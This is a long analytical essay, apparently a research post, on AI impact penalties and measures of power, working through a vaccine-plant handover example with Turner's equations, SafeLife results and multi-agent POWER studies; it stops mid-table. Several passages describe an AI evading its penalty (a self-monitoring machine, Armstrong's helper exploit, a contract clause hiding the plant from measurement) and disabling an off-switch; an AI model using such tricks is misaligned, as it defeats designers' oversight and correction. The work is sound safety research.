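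Random goals over so many situations would have been too hard to learn, so the researchers used only one auxiliary goal. The AI first wandered at random and collected 100,000 views of the game. A neural network learned to compress each view into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. By design, this reward had nothing to do with green cells. The AI then spent a million steps learning how much of the reward it could attain. In most tasks, it spent about four million more learning its real task under the penalty, while the penalty's weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this AI with the same type of learner trained without a penalty.

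| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized learner's | Reward, against the unpenalized learner's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while generators add yellow ones at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

These are good results for a single auxiliary goal that a network generated from random exploration, but they were sensitive to the settings. Raising the final weight far enough made the AI stop moving, and using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, which surprised the researchers. The paper says that its method and tests "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent". The yellow generators act on their own, but they have no goals for the AI to share.

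### What researchers have tried since

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, had suggested using it with several players who cooperate or compete. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, adds a game between a person and an AI in which the person tells the AI its goal only after play has begun. The AI does best by staying ready for a range of goals. The person in this game only has to announce a goal, while the ministry has a plant to run.

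*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to a handover. It criticises earlier methods for considering only how an action affects the AI's own future abilities. In its gridworld, two agents each need a hammer, wood and the only key to a factory to make a box. The first agent's reward includes the second's, multiplied by a weight the designers set. In the version where both agents are active at once, a first agent with a weight of 0 takes the key away and scores −24, while the second scores −123. If the weight is above about 0.011, the first agent returns the key, which lowers its own score by one point and raises the second agent's to −33. If the weight is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first.

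The second agent pursues its own task and takes no requests, so its compliance is 0. The first benefits from the second's success because the designers made that success part of its reward. This is essentially the third row of the handover table. But Alamdari and colleagues used no auxiliary-goal penalty, so their results measure how generous the first agent becomes but not how large its penalty for returning the key would be.

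*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) studies agents that cause harm only in combination. A supervising process penalizes them jointly, but the model assumes that each agent's task reward and movements depend only on its own situation and actions, so no agent could take over something another had built. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the formula to systems such as language-model agents by replacing the AI's attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers. The evidence on how an auxiliary-goal penalty treats principals with their own goals is therefore still the arithmetic above.

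### Is the zero a mistake?

Turner's own account of his aim gives the strongest reason to call the zero a blind spot. In *Can we get impact measurement right?*, he wrote that he wants the agent to do the goal "without it becoming more able to do the goal". Auxiliary goals were a way to measure this without relying on the goal itself, which might be wrong. They work as long as an AI that becomes much better at its own goal also becomes better at most others. Turner and colleagues took their success with only five random goals as evidence that this holds, and the SafeLife paper gives a similar explanation of why one was enough. This condition fails in a handover to a like-minded ministry, where the AI's own goal gains 81 units and the auxiliary goals gain none, so the experiments don't show that the method works in this case.

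The argument for a score of 0 starts from the designers' wish to correct a badly specified goal. Suppose they discover after the handover that they told the AI to maximize doses sold. If the AI had kept the plant, it would have 100 units to use in pursuing the mistaken goal or resisting correction. With an independent ministry in charge, it has 10. Switching the AI off wouldn't interrupt the vaccinations, and no request from it could change what the plant is used for, so a score above 0 would penalize the AI for power it doesn't have.

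This is a good argument about what the AI can do after the handover, but it is less relevant to how the AI chose the recipient. An AI that wanted to sell doses would look for a company with the same goal, and if that company took no orders from the AI, the score would again be 0. Correcting the AI would then leave the mistake in the company's own plans. The score would also be 0 if the recipient were a machine that the AI had built to share its goal and then left alone, and few people would accept that answer. A score of 0 seems right for the ministry because it is a public body with a claim to the plant and officials who can change their minds, but the calculation includes none of this.

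So if the estimate of $o$ is sound, the score of zero correctly measures the power the AI retains. But it doesn't measure well what the AI could gain from the handover, and it doesn't limit how much the AI will build for principals who share its goal. Designers who want such a limit have to measure how well the AI can expect to achieve its own goal.

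## Third step: scoring the handover on the AI's own goal

Turner made this change in early 2020 because he wanted to know whether an auxiliary-goal penalty would still work on an AI far more capable than its designers. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival, with a reward of 1 for every moment the AI is running. Survival is a good stand-in for power, because money, allies and control over buildings all help an AI to keep running. But a very capable AI might find a way around the penalty. In Turner's example, it builds a machine that watches its behaviour and steps in whenever it starts working towards survival, so its attainable utility for survival never rises. The AI could then become vastly better at achieving its real goal without any penalty. A handover to a like-minded ministry has the same result, even if the AI isn't trying to evade the penalty.

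To fix this, Turner dropped the auxiliary goals and measured the AI's attainable utility on its own goal. He reasoned that an AI gathers power to do better at its own goal, so penalizing it whenever it becomes better able to achieve that goal removes its reason to gather power. The trick with the machine also stops working, because the measured goal is now the AI's real goal.

The AI maximizes its reward $R$ minus the penalty, so he considered whether it could become much better at earning this penalized score while its attainable utility for $R$ stayed flat. It can't, because subtracting the penalty means the most it can get of that score is never more than the most it can get of $R$. This assumes the AI's own goal is the reward that the designers wrote down, which may be false of a misaligned AI.

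### Equations 2 to 5

Turner arrived at his final formula in four steps. He numbered the auxiliary-goal penalty as equation 1, and equation 2 is the same formula with the AI's own reward in place of the auxiliary one:

$$(2)\qquad \lambda\,\frac{\left|Q_R(s,a)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)\right|}{Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The trouble with equation 2 is that $Q_R(s,a)$ includes the reward the AI earns at this very step as well as everything it can expect afterwards. The AI would therefore pay for all of its extra reward, even a small one-off gain that left it no more powerful than before. Turner wanted to penalize only the gain in power, so he took the immediate reward out. Write $V_a$ for the attainable utility that the AI can expect to have after taking action $a$, and $V_\varnothing$ for the same thing after doing nothing for a step:

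$$(3)\qquad \lambda\,\frac{\left|V_a-V_\varnothing\right|}{Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Equation 3 lets the AI collect any amount of reward in the moment, as long as this doesn't change what it can achieve later. Turner credits Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, with pointing out that this is safe only if it is safe for an AI to grab reward one step at a time.

The denominator is a problem too. It grows as the AI becomes more powerful, so the penalty shrinks when it matters most. Also, one step of idleness costs a powerful AI very little. Suppose the AI can start the vaccine plant tomorrow if it doesn't start today, and a day's delay costs it 1 unit. Starting today leaves it with an attainable utility of 100, and waiting leaves it with 99. By equation 3, the penalty for starting is 1/99, or about 0.01, although the plant will make the AI ten times as able to achieve its goal. Turner's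 answer was to divide by the cost of doing nothing, which is the difference between the best the AI can do from its present situation, $V_R(s)$, and the best it can do if it idles for a step first:

$$(4)\qquad \lambda\,\frac{\left|V_a-V_\varnothing\right|}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

Waiting loses 1 unit, so the penalty for starting today is now 1/1 = 1. If doing nothing is already the best plan, the denominator is 0, and Turner's rule is to do nothing.

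His last change was to stop penalizing losses. In the auxiliary version, penalizing losses discourages the AI from wedging crates into corners. But an AI that passes up a chance to advance its own goal is being cautious, which is what the designers want. Equation 5 therefore counts only increases:

$$(5)\qquad \lambda\,\frac{\max\left(V_a-V_\varnothing,\;0\right)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

This also removes an oddity of the auxiliary-goal penalty, which rose by a further 0.9 when an AI that had already built the plant gave it to an independent ministry. Equation 5 adds no penalty for giving the plant away later, because the AI's attainable utility on its own goal either falls or stays the same.

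### The handover's scores

The scoring of the example leaves out immediate reward and the discounting of later rewards. It again treats building the plant and giving it away as one decision, with never building it as the baseline. Equation 3 then gives the same scores as equation 2, and equation 4 gives the same scores as equation 5.

Compared with doing nothing, a handover raises the AI's attainable utility on its own goal by 90 × max($c$, $o$). If the ministry ignores requests, this increase is 90 × $c$. Equation 2 divides it by 10, so with a weight of 1 the penalty is 9 × $c$. Equation 5 divides it by the utility the AI gives up by doing nothing. That is 90, because the AI's best option for its goal is to keep the plant and reach 100, so the penalty is $c$ times the weight.

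| Situation | $c$ | $o$ | Auxiliary-goal penalty | Equation 2 | Equation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps the plant | – | – | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Handover: the ministry neither shares the goal nor obeys | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handover: the ministry shares the goal and ignores requests | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Handover: the ministry shares the goal fully and ignores requests | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
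| Handover: the ministry shares the goal and grants some requests | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Handover: the ministry cares little about the goal but obeys | 0.2 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

Handing the plant to a ministry that fully shares the AI's goal now incurs the same penalty as keeping it. This closes the gap in the auxiliary-goal penalty but creates another. The ministry in the last row, which will make paint if the AI asks, has the same own-goal score as a ministry that would refuse. These are very different situations for a designer who worries that the goal is wrong and will need correcting.

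The score from equation 5 also depends on what else the AI could have done. Under the contract described earlier, the ministry owns the site from the first day and the AI can't keep the plant, so the handover is the AI's best plan. If $c$ is 0.9, the increase is 81 and the loss from doing nothing is also 81, so the penalty is 1. If $c$ is 0.1, both numbers are 9 and the penalty is still 1. The contract that reduced the auxiliary-goal penalty to 0 therefore raises the equation 5 penalty to its maximum, however little the ministry shares the goal.

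Adding a bigger option has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI could also seize the country's whole industry and reach 10,000 units of its goal. Doing nothing would then forgo 9,990 units, so handing the plant to the ministry with $c$ = 0.9 scores 81/9,990, or about 0.008, and keeping the plant scores about 0.009. Both now look harmless beside the seizure, which scores 1, and that seems sensible because the seizure is far more dangerous. But the handover's score has fallen by a factor of more than 100 without any change to the plant or the ministry.

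### Nothing or everything

Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers, criticized the proposal in the comments soon after it appeared. Krakovna wrote that it sets the reward for the task directly against the penalty. She thought such an AI would probably either do nothing or just maximize its reward, depending on the weight of the penalty, and would be useless in both cases. She believed Shah had made this point somewhere.

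The handover shows how this happens. Suppose the AI's score is what it expects to achieve, minus $m$ for every unit by which this exceeds what it would achieve by doing nothing. With a ministry that ignores requests, the score after a handover is:

$$10 + 90c - m \times 90c \;=\; 10 + (1-m)\times 90c$$

| Plan | Score at $m$ = 0.5 | Score at $m$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Handover with $c$ = 0.5 | 32.5 | −35 |
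| Handover with $c$ = 0.9 | 50.5 | −71 |
| Handover with $c$ = 1, or keeping the plant | 55 | −80 |

If $m$ is below 1, each unit the AI gains is still worth having after the penalty, so the AI wants as many as it can get and ranks the plans as it would with no penalty. If $m$ is above 1, the penalty on each unit exceeds the unit's value, so the AI builds nothing. (If forced to build the plant, it would look for a ministry that would leave the plant idle.) No weight makes it build the plant and give it to the ministry with $c$ = 0.9 when it could keep the plant instead. The auxiliary-goal penalty gave the AI a good reason to hand over the plant, but the own-goal penalty gives it none, because a perfectly like-minded ministry only ties with keeping the plant, and any other ministry does worse than one of the alternatives.

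Here $m$ is $\lambda$ divided by the equation's denominator, so the change comes at $\lambda = 10$ under equation 2 and at $\lambda = 90$ under equation 5.

Designers usually choose the weight by starting high and lowering it, but this method also has a problem here. Turner argued that it avoids catastrophe if the penalty for a catastrophic plan is, say, ten times that for the most drastic plan the designers would accept. As the weight falls, an AI of this type first takes the plan with the most benefit per unit of penalty. The method therefore depends on the catastrophic plan having a lower ratio of benefit to penalty than the acceptable one.

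With the own-goal penalty, the ratios of gain to penalty in the example are all the same. Seizing the country's industry has a penalty about 123 times that of the like-minded handover, which easily meets Turner's condition, but it also does 123 times as much for the AI's goal. The AI therefore does nothing when the weight is just above 9,990 and seizes the industry when it is just below. The auxiliary-goal penalty avoids this because the gain and the penalty can vary separately. The handover with $c$ = 0.9 and $o$ = 0 brings the AI 81 units at a penalty of 0, so as the weight is lowered, it becomes attractive long before any seizure does.

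Shah's own comments reached a related conclusion with algebra. He considered an AI that follows the best possible plan for its goal in a predictable world. Under equation 5, each step of that plan incurs a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. He added up these penalties over an endless future, got an infinite total, and concluded that the AI would rather do nothing forever than switch to the best plan for good, whatever the task. The total is infinite because he discounted the rewards but not the penalties. With both discounted, it is finite, and an AI with a small enough penalty weight would follow the best plan. But his main complaint still holds, because the penalty per step is the same whether the best plan is to water a garden or to conquer a country, and a penalty on power should distinguish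 them.

Shah then replaced the changing denominator with a constant. If doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was, the penalty amounts to subtracting, in every situation, a fixed fraction of the utility the AI could attain there, so the AI is penalized more for reaching better situations. He thought this was closer to two older ideas, *satisficing* and *quantilization*, which he would rather use because they are simpler. In satisficing, an AI stops at a result that is good enough. In quantilization, it picks at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions instead of always choosing the best one.

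The all-or-nothing result arises because the penalty grows in proportion to the benefit. A designer could use a penalty that grows faster, such as the square of the increase divided by 100. An increase of 90 would then leave the AI with 10 + 90 − 81 = 19, while an increase of 50 would leave it with 10 + 50 − 25 = 35, the highest score it can get. This AI would build the plant, and its behaviour would be moderate in a sense, but it would achieve this by preferring a less effective ministry, with $c$ of about 0.56, to one that wholeheartedly wanted to prevent deaths.

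The own-goal score still correctly measures what the AI stands to gain from someone else's work, which is 81 units with the like-minded ministry. The problem comes from subtracting that gain from the AI's reasons to act, even though the gain is why the AI would act.

### The factory manager

Shah had a more basic doubt about whether the idea meant anything. Optimizing for something means acting over time so that there will be more of it. Becoming more able to optimize for it means acting now so that one can later get more of it than one otherwise could. The only difference he could find was that some actions bring a reward immediately, and an AI limited to those actions would be too short-sighted to be useful.

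In reply, Turner imagined telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month, but threatening to fire him if he increased production capacity or upgraded the machines. The manager can still plan ahead and deal with problems before they happen, using the capacity he started with. Turner then compared three plans. In the first, the manager makes ten paperclips a day. In the second, he also makes ten a day, but he has taken over the planet and controls a conglomerate that could make millions of paperclips. In the third, he takes over the planet and makes the millions.

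The first two plans produce the same number of paperclips, but the second manager is clearly more powerful. The distinction Turner wants is therefore real, and the own-goal penalty respects it, because unused capacity adds to the penalty without producing any paperclips. But a manager who cares only about paperclips would never want the second plan. His real choice is between the first and the third, and the weight determines which he chooses, as it does with the vaccine plant.

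Shah replied that the example makes sense only because he already understands "production capacity" and "machines", and he wasn't sure exactly what they include. He asked whether the manager may repair a broken machine, buy another factory, force the workers to stay longer, spread propaganda that causes other people to hand over paperclips, or find a source of steel that leads to fewer defects. He also asked what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer.

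Applying the equations to these questions gives different answers from a factory owner's. Suppose a pump fails after the handover and half of the plant stops. With $c$ = 1, the AI's attainable utility on its own goal falls from 100 to 55. If the AI mends the pump, it returns to 100, and since the comparison is with doing nothing, equation 2 gives a penalty of 45/55, or about 0.8. An owner would call this maintenance, but under equation 2 it counts as an expansion. Longer hours and better steel also count as expansions if their benefits come later. So does the propaganda, the item on Shah's list most like a handover, since in both cases other people do the work that advances the goal.

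Turner called these good questions and said he still felt there was something in the idea. He promised either to write more or to think about it further and explain why he agreed with Shah. He told another reader that he had wanted the AI to be free to use roughly the resources it has, with a serious penalty for gaining many more. He compared this to a walker who is 1,050 feet above sea level and may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. He conceded that equation 5 doesn't do this, because it penalizes an AI for moving towards its objective.

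That reader had worried about an AI that makes paperclips and can only begin by moving its arm towards the wire. Equation 5 discourages that movement because it earns nothing itself but brings the reward closer. Another reader compared an action that earns 1 unit every time with a longer plan that earns nothing until its last step, when it earns more than repeating the action would have. An AI under equation 5 might repeat the action indefinitely, even if the longer plan needed only patience and no extra resources. This objection nearly rules out equation 5 for the vaccine plant, since no vaccine exists until the AI has finished many steps that earn nothing.

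### What counts as doing nothing

Some of these difficulties come from the baseline. Shah pointed out that an AI with perfect foresight, in a predictable world, never becomes more able to achieve its goal. If it could always build the plant and was always going to, then strictly speaking it had 100 units from the start, and building the plant adds nothing. The example starts from 10 only because its baseline is a world where the AI never builds. On Shah's reading, the penalty measures how far the AI is from a deliberately less informed expectation, such as what it would achieve if it idled for a while and then did its best.

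Turner replied that by power, people mean opportunities that are easy to exploit, ones that an agent with roughly human intelligence would notice and use. A large sum of money makes an AI more powerful in this sense even if the AI expected it. He seems right about how people use the word, but designers would still have to decide which opportunities count as easy. A friendly ministry is a hard case because anyone can see that it will make vaccines, but an AI can't use it for anything else.

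Armstrong found a way to exploit the one-step baseline, and Turner noted that a reader called Ofer had spotted the problem first. The AI spends several turns building a helper machine that shares its goal. If the AI finishes on time, the machine will hold it back for one turn and then start work. If the AI finishes a turn late, the machine will start work at once. Continuing or pausing at any turn therefore leads to the same result, so the measured increase is 0, and the AI ends up with a powerful helper. Armstrong thought the underlying weakness was that an AI can restrict its own future actions and so alter its attainable utility.

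A ministry could serve the same purpose as the machine. The AI might add a clause to the handover contract that keeps the plant closed for one day if the AI finishes on schedule and lets it open immediately if the AI finishes a day late. On every day of construction, working and resting would then lead to the same opening date. The clause would look like a pointless formality, but it would hide the whole plant from the measurement. Turner at first expected this problem to be another fixable detail, though he admitted it had survived all his other improvements. Later he thought it somewhat more likely than not that it has no clean solution.

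Krakovna objected instead that the penalty measures too little. She imagined a general AI whose task is to design new viruses in a laboratory. The own-goal penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, because that would make it better at its task, but not from letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic, because that wouldn't. A penalty based on random auxiliary goals is more likely to register such damage, since a pandemic makes many of those goals harder to achieve. She also remarked that if the AI's goal were what people really want, nobody would need a penalty.

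Turner accepted that his version would do badly at preventing ordinary side effects, and called it "wildly inappropriate" for environments like SafeLife. He was thinking of a superintelligent AI, which he expected to avoid breaking vases while people had power over it, because breaking them would get it into trouble. On that view, the AI's power is what needs to be controlled. This focus is reasonable if the catastrophic convergence conjecture is true, but Krakovna wasn't convinced that it is. She pointed out that many of the global disasters people fear, such as pandemics and accidental nuclear war, don't require anyone to take over the world.

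### The one test

Turner reported a single check of equation 5, in the off-switch gridworld, which has only about 19 possible situations. With the simple auxiliary-goal version, the AI had disabled the switch and finished the level at weights of up to 1. With equation 5, it disabled the switch only at weights of 0.125 or less.

That looks like an improvement, but the two equations divide by different things, so their weights aren't directly comparable. In this room, an AI that leaves the switch alone can't reach its target, so it must either resist correction or fail its task. The room therefore can't be used to test whether an AI under equation 5 would do something useful in a moderate way, which is the point in dispute. The number 0.125 also fits Shah's algebra fairly well. If each step towards a reward of 1 is penalised by about the full weight, a route of eight such steps stops being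 worthwhile at a weight of about one eighth.

Krakovna objected that the method had not been validated experimentally. Turner called this incorrect, though he admitted that he hadn't validated it thoroughly. She replied that a test in one gridworld was far from enough, and later suggested an environment in which the AI can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. To pass, the AI would have to choose the first option at some weight, and not just switch between the other two. The vaccine plant would make a similar test if the AI could hand the plant to a ministry with $c$ = 0.9, keep it, or build nothing. By the arithmetic above, an AI under equation 5 would go straight from building nothing to keeping the plant as the weight was lowered.

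At the end of his 2020 series, Turner put the chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists at 25%. He was 65% confident that, for a superhuman AI, penalizing gains on its own goal is better than penalizing gains on other goals. Answering a reader later, he wrote that over the past year he had come to think the own-goal penalty was worse than a penalty on the AI's average gain across many goals, because the average penalty gives the AI more sensible incentives. He still thought there might be a good way to penalize an AI for becoming better at its own goal, but he didn't think equation 5 was it.

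No later published work seems to test the own-goal penalty. Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiments, published the same year, used a randomly generated goal. More recent work also keeps the measured goals separate from the task. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a design for AI systems that accept correction, with five components in a strict order of priority. One limits the AI's impact with an extended version of AUP, and another is the reward for the task. Overman and Bayati define the penalty over auxiliary goals that the designer supplies in addition to the main one.

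## Fourth step: scoring the AI and its principals together

The penalties described so far measure only the AI. They treat the ministry as part of the AI's surroundings, although it has goals of its own and has just acquired a vaccine plant. Since 2021, several researchers have tried to measure the power of two or more agents at once. The earliest attempts extended POWER, Turner's measure of the average utility an agent can attain across many possible goals.

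### POWER for one agent

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which contains Turner's theorems on optimal behaviour, define POWER as:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a distribution of possible goals, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over them. $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the attainable utility for goal $R$ from situation $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that power should reflect only what an agent can do about the future, so the formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the present situation. The fraction in front keeps the result finite for agents that look very far ahead. For example, an agent that earns 1 at every step forever has an attainable utility of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the first 1 leaves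 $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the fraction gives a POWER of 1.

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, explains the idea with an agent that doesn't yet know what its goal will be. On a 3×3 grid, such an agent would do best to stand in the centre, because every cell is within two steps of it, while opposite corners are four steps apart. Harris accordingly calculated that the centre has more POWER than the corners.

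In the handover, the AI's POWER is nearly the same as its retained power. Suppose the designers average over 100 equally likely goals, one of which is preventing deaths. After a handover to the ministry with $c$ = 0.9 and $o$ = 0, the AI can achieve 91 units of that goal and 10 units of each of the other 99. Its POWER is the average, 10.81, compared with 10 if it had built nothing and 100 if it had kept the plant.

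A reader asked Harris why one should average over goals, since a superhuman AI that was bad at everything except making paperclips would still be powerful in the ordinary sense. Harris replied that such an AI's POWER would rise as it gathered resources that suit almost any goal, then fall, eventually to zero, as it spent them on paperclips. That is a good answer if the AI gathers the resources itself. But if the ministry owns the plant's site and materials from the first day, the AI's POWER barely rises at any stage, even though its own goal gains 81 units.

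### Adding other people

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extended the measure to several agents. They begin with someone working on a team project, who has a goal for the result but doesn't control what the rest of the team does. If his teammates are fully cooperative, they ask him what he wants and do it, so he can get the best possible result whatever his goal is. If they are hostile, they sabotage whatever he attempts. More often they pursue their own goals, which partly overlap with his. Stavrianos and Turner model this as a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only his own.

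The helpful team corresponds to a fully obedient ministry ($o$ = 1). The team raises the worker's POWER because it changes course whenever his goal changes. A like-minded ministry corresponds to the teammates who pursue their own ends. The saboteurs have no counterpart in the handover example, because the ministry can refuse to help but never takes away the AI's original 10 units.

Turner first thought of power among several agents as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts. By that standard, even an obedient ministry would add nothing to an agent's power, because the measure would assume that the ministry resists. He decided this wasn't quite right, and he and Stavrianos instead ask how well an agent can do given how the others actually behave.

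Their formal model is a *Bayesian game*. Each player has a type, which here means a goal, and the types come from a joint distribution that everybody knows. Each player sees his own type and picks an action without seeing what the others pick. The POWER of player $i$ is then:

$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is the player's goal, $a_i$ is his action, and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the other players' strategies, meaning what each of them would do for each goal they might have. The function $f_i$ is the player's expected reward. It depends on his beliefs about the other players' goals, and his own goal can be evidence about theirs because the goals come from a joint distribution.

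A player's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula for his POWER, so getting better at the game changes only other players' POWER. One reader, Adam Shimi, remarked that using the measure now requires predicting what all the other players will do, which is itself a hard problem. In the handover, that means estimating $o$.

### When one player's gain is another's loss

Stavrianos and Turner's main result is about *constant-sum games*, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number $c$ however they play. (This $c$ is unrelated to agreement.) They prove that the players' POWERs add up to at least $c$, and to exactly $c$ if and only if the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

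For example, suppose Dora and Emil each put a coin on the table. If the coins show the same side, Dora gets 1 and Emil gets 0. Otherwise Emil gets 1 and Dora gets 0, so their payoffs always add up to the constant 1. Now suppose both always show heads. Dora can get 1 by carrying on, and Emil could get 1 by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, so the total is 2, although only one of them can win. If they both toss their coins instead, each can expect 1/2 whatever he or she does, and the total is 1.

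The proof uses the fact that each player's best reply earns at least as much as his actual choice. The actual choices earn the constant in total, so the payoffs from the best replies add up to at least the constant. The two totals are equal only when everyone is already making a best reply, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Turner had expected the total to stay the same however people played, so the theorem surprised him. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reader, found it odd that the players have more power in total the worse they all play, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this intuition was wrong, because players can exploit each other's mistakes. He seems right, but it means that the total isn't an amount of something people could divide among themselves, since in the first version of the coin game it counts one prize twice.

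Stavrianos and Turner take the theorem as a sign that power becomes scarce as agents become more capable, which would support the catastrophic convergence conjecture. The theorem is weak support in a case like the vaccine plant, where the AI and a like-minded ministry both do better once the plant exists. It also assumes that the agents' goals change together. If Dora came to want the coins to differ, Emil would have to start wanting them to match to keep their rewards adding up to 1.

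### When everyone wants the same thing

The opposite extreme is a game in which all players have identical rewards. Stavrianos and Turner suspected, but didn't prove, that the players' POWERs then add up to the total of each player's best case. Stavrianos later told a reader that they had proved the constant-sum case and strongly suspected this one.

The claim, taken literally, fails if the players coordinate badly. Suppose the AI and the ministry both want only to prevent deaths. The AI chooses the vials for the vaccine and the ministry chooses the syringes. They prevent 50 deaths if both use the old standard, 100 if both use the new one, and none if they choose differently. When both use the old standard, neither can prevent more deaths by switching alone. Each then has a POWER of 50, although the best case for each is 100.

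In a follow-up that June, Stavrianos used a weaker claim that does hold, that with identical rewards, one set of actions is best for every player at once. He then separated two reasons why a group may fall short:

$$\sum_i u_i(a) \;\le\; \max_a \sum_i u_i(a) \;\le\; \sum_i \max_a u_i(a)$$

The left side is the players' total payoff from their actual choices, $a$. The middle is the highest total they could get, and the right is the total they would get if each could have his own favourite outcome. With the vials, these numbers are 100, 200 and 200, so the whole loss comes from poor coordination. In the coin game they are 1, 1 and 2, so the whole loss comes from conflicting goals. Stavrianos took the gap between the middle and the right as a possible measure of how badly the players' goals fit together, but he couldn't yet say how it relates to the scarcity of POWER.

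### A human and an AI on a grid

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER for two agents in small simulated worlds. Two agents that keep adapting to each other may settle into any of several equilibria, and an agent's POWER can depend on which one they reach. Harris and Suo avoided this by assuming that an AI learns much faster than a person. They first trained an agent representing a human to find the best behaviour for each of many random goals while the AI moved at random. Then they froze what the human agent had learned and trained the AI on its own goals against it. Finally, they calculated how well each agent could expect to do from each situation, averaged over the pairs of goals.

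The human agent never adapts to the trained AI, so its POWER measures how well it does with behavior that no longer suits its environment. A person who noticed what the AI was doing might do better.

The first world was a 3×3 grid. The two agents could each stand on any cell, even the same one, so there were 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. A goal assigned each joint state a random reward between 0 and 1.

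In one version, the two agents always had the same goal. Because they acted at the same moments and received the same rewards, their POWERs were necessarily identical in all 81 states. The human's POWER was highest when both agents stood in the centre. It was 0.9139 with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, and 0.9206 with the positions swapped. The human agent thus gained slightly more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own, presumably because the AI was better at using it.

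In another version, Harris and Suo drew the two goals independently. The human's POWER was now lowest where the AI had the most options. The AI's POWER still depended on its own position but hardly at all on the human's. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs was about −0.5. Harris and Suo call this *instrumental misalignment by default*, because the agents compete over positions even though their goals are unrelated.

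Harris and Suo also mixed the two versions by giving the agents the same goal with some probability and independent goals otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWERs rose to 0 when that probability reached about 0.2. That threshold depends on this way of mixing, so it isn't an estimate of how much alignment a real AI needs. They warn that correlation is a crude measure, since two goals can agree almost everywhere and still conflict over the outcomes the AI wants most.

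The follow-up used only independent goals and a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 961 joint states. With short-sighted agents, the human's POWER in one position was 0.680 when the AI stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction with more ways out. Harris and Suo then barred the agents from sharing a cell, which left 930 states. The human's POWER was now lower with the AI in the corridor (0.640) than at the junction (0.651), because the AI in the corridor blocked the human's way.

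| Correlation between the two POWERs in the maze | Short-sighted agents ($\gamma$ = 0.1) | Far-sighted agents ($\gamma$ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| The agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| The agents can't share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Banning shared cells made short-sighted agents compete less, because both lost options by standing next to each other, but it made far-sighted agents compete more. The far-sighted AI had its highest POWER in the few states where the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from being able to seal it. This effect appeared rather suddenly as $\gamma$ rose above about 0.9.

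Harris and Suo call these results existence proofs and say that their conclusions rest on examples, not a systematic study. The rewards are also artificial. They depend on where both agents stand, so when the AI moves one cell, the human faces a new set of random rewards. An AI that moves for its own benefit therefore disturbs the human even when they aren't competing for anything in particular. Turner gives a broader caution in a notice he later added to his own copy of the 2021 post. He calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals, because rewards shape an AI's behaviour during training rather than telling it what to want.

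A reader of Harris and Suo's work raised a harder problem about agents with identical goals. Suppose two agents want to build the same house, but neither can see inside the other's mind. Each might reason that if it dies, nobody can be sure the house will turn out right. Each would then protect itself and gather resources to do so, and the two might fight over them. Harris conceded that the model barely covers imperfect information. The AI trains with full knowledge of how the human behaves, and the human trains before the AI has learned anything.

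The worry also applies to the vaccine plant. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the ministry shares its goal completely and a 20% chance that it doesn't share it at all. The AI then expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 units if it hands over the plant and 100 if it keeps it. The ministry may have the same doubts about the AI, so both might try to keep the plant even though both want fewer deaths. Identical POWERs in every state, as on the 3×3 grid, are therefore evidence about agents that are certain they share a goal, and real principals rarely have that certainty.

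### Whether the goals vary together

Harris and Suo's two versions of the 3×3 grid differed only in how the goals were paired, and this determined whether the human's position mattered to the AI's POWER. How the goals are paired also determines the score of the handover. An example is a ministry that shares the AI's goal fully and ignores its requests, so that $c$ = 1 and $o$ = 0, with the score averaged over so many goals that no single one makes a difference.

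If the ministry's goal stays fixed while the AI's varies, the AI's POWER stays at 10, for the same reason that the auxiliary-goal penalty was 0. If the two goals always vary together, the AI's POWER is 100, because whenever the AI wants roads, the ministry wants them too and uses the plant to get them without being asked.

| Situation | AI's POWER if the ministry's goal is fixed | AI's POWER if the goals vary together |
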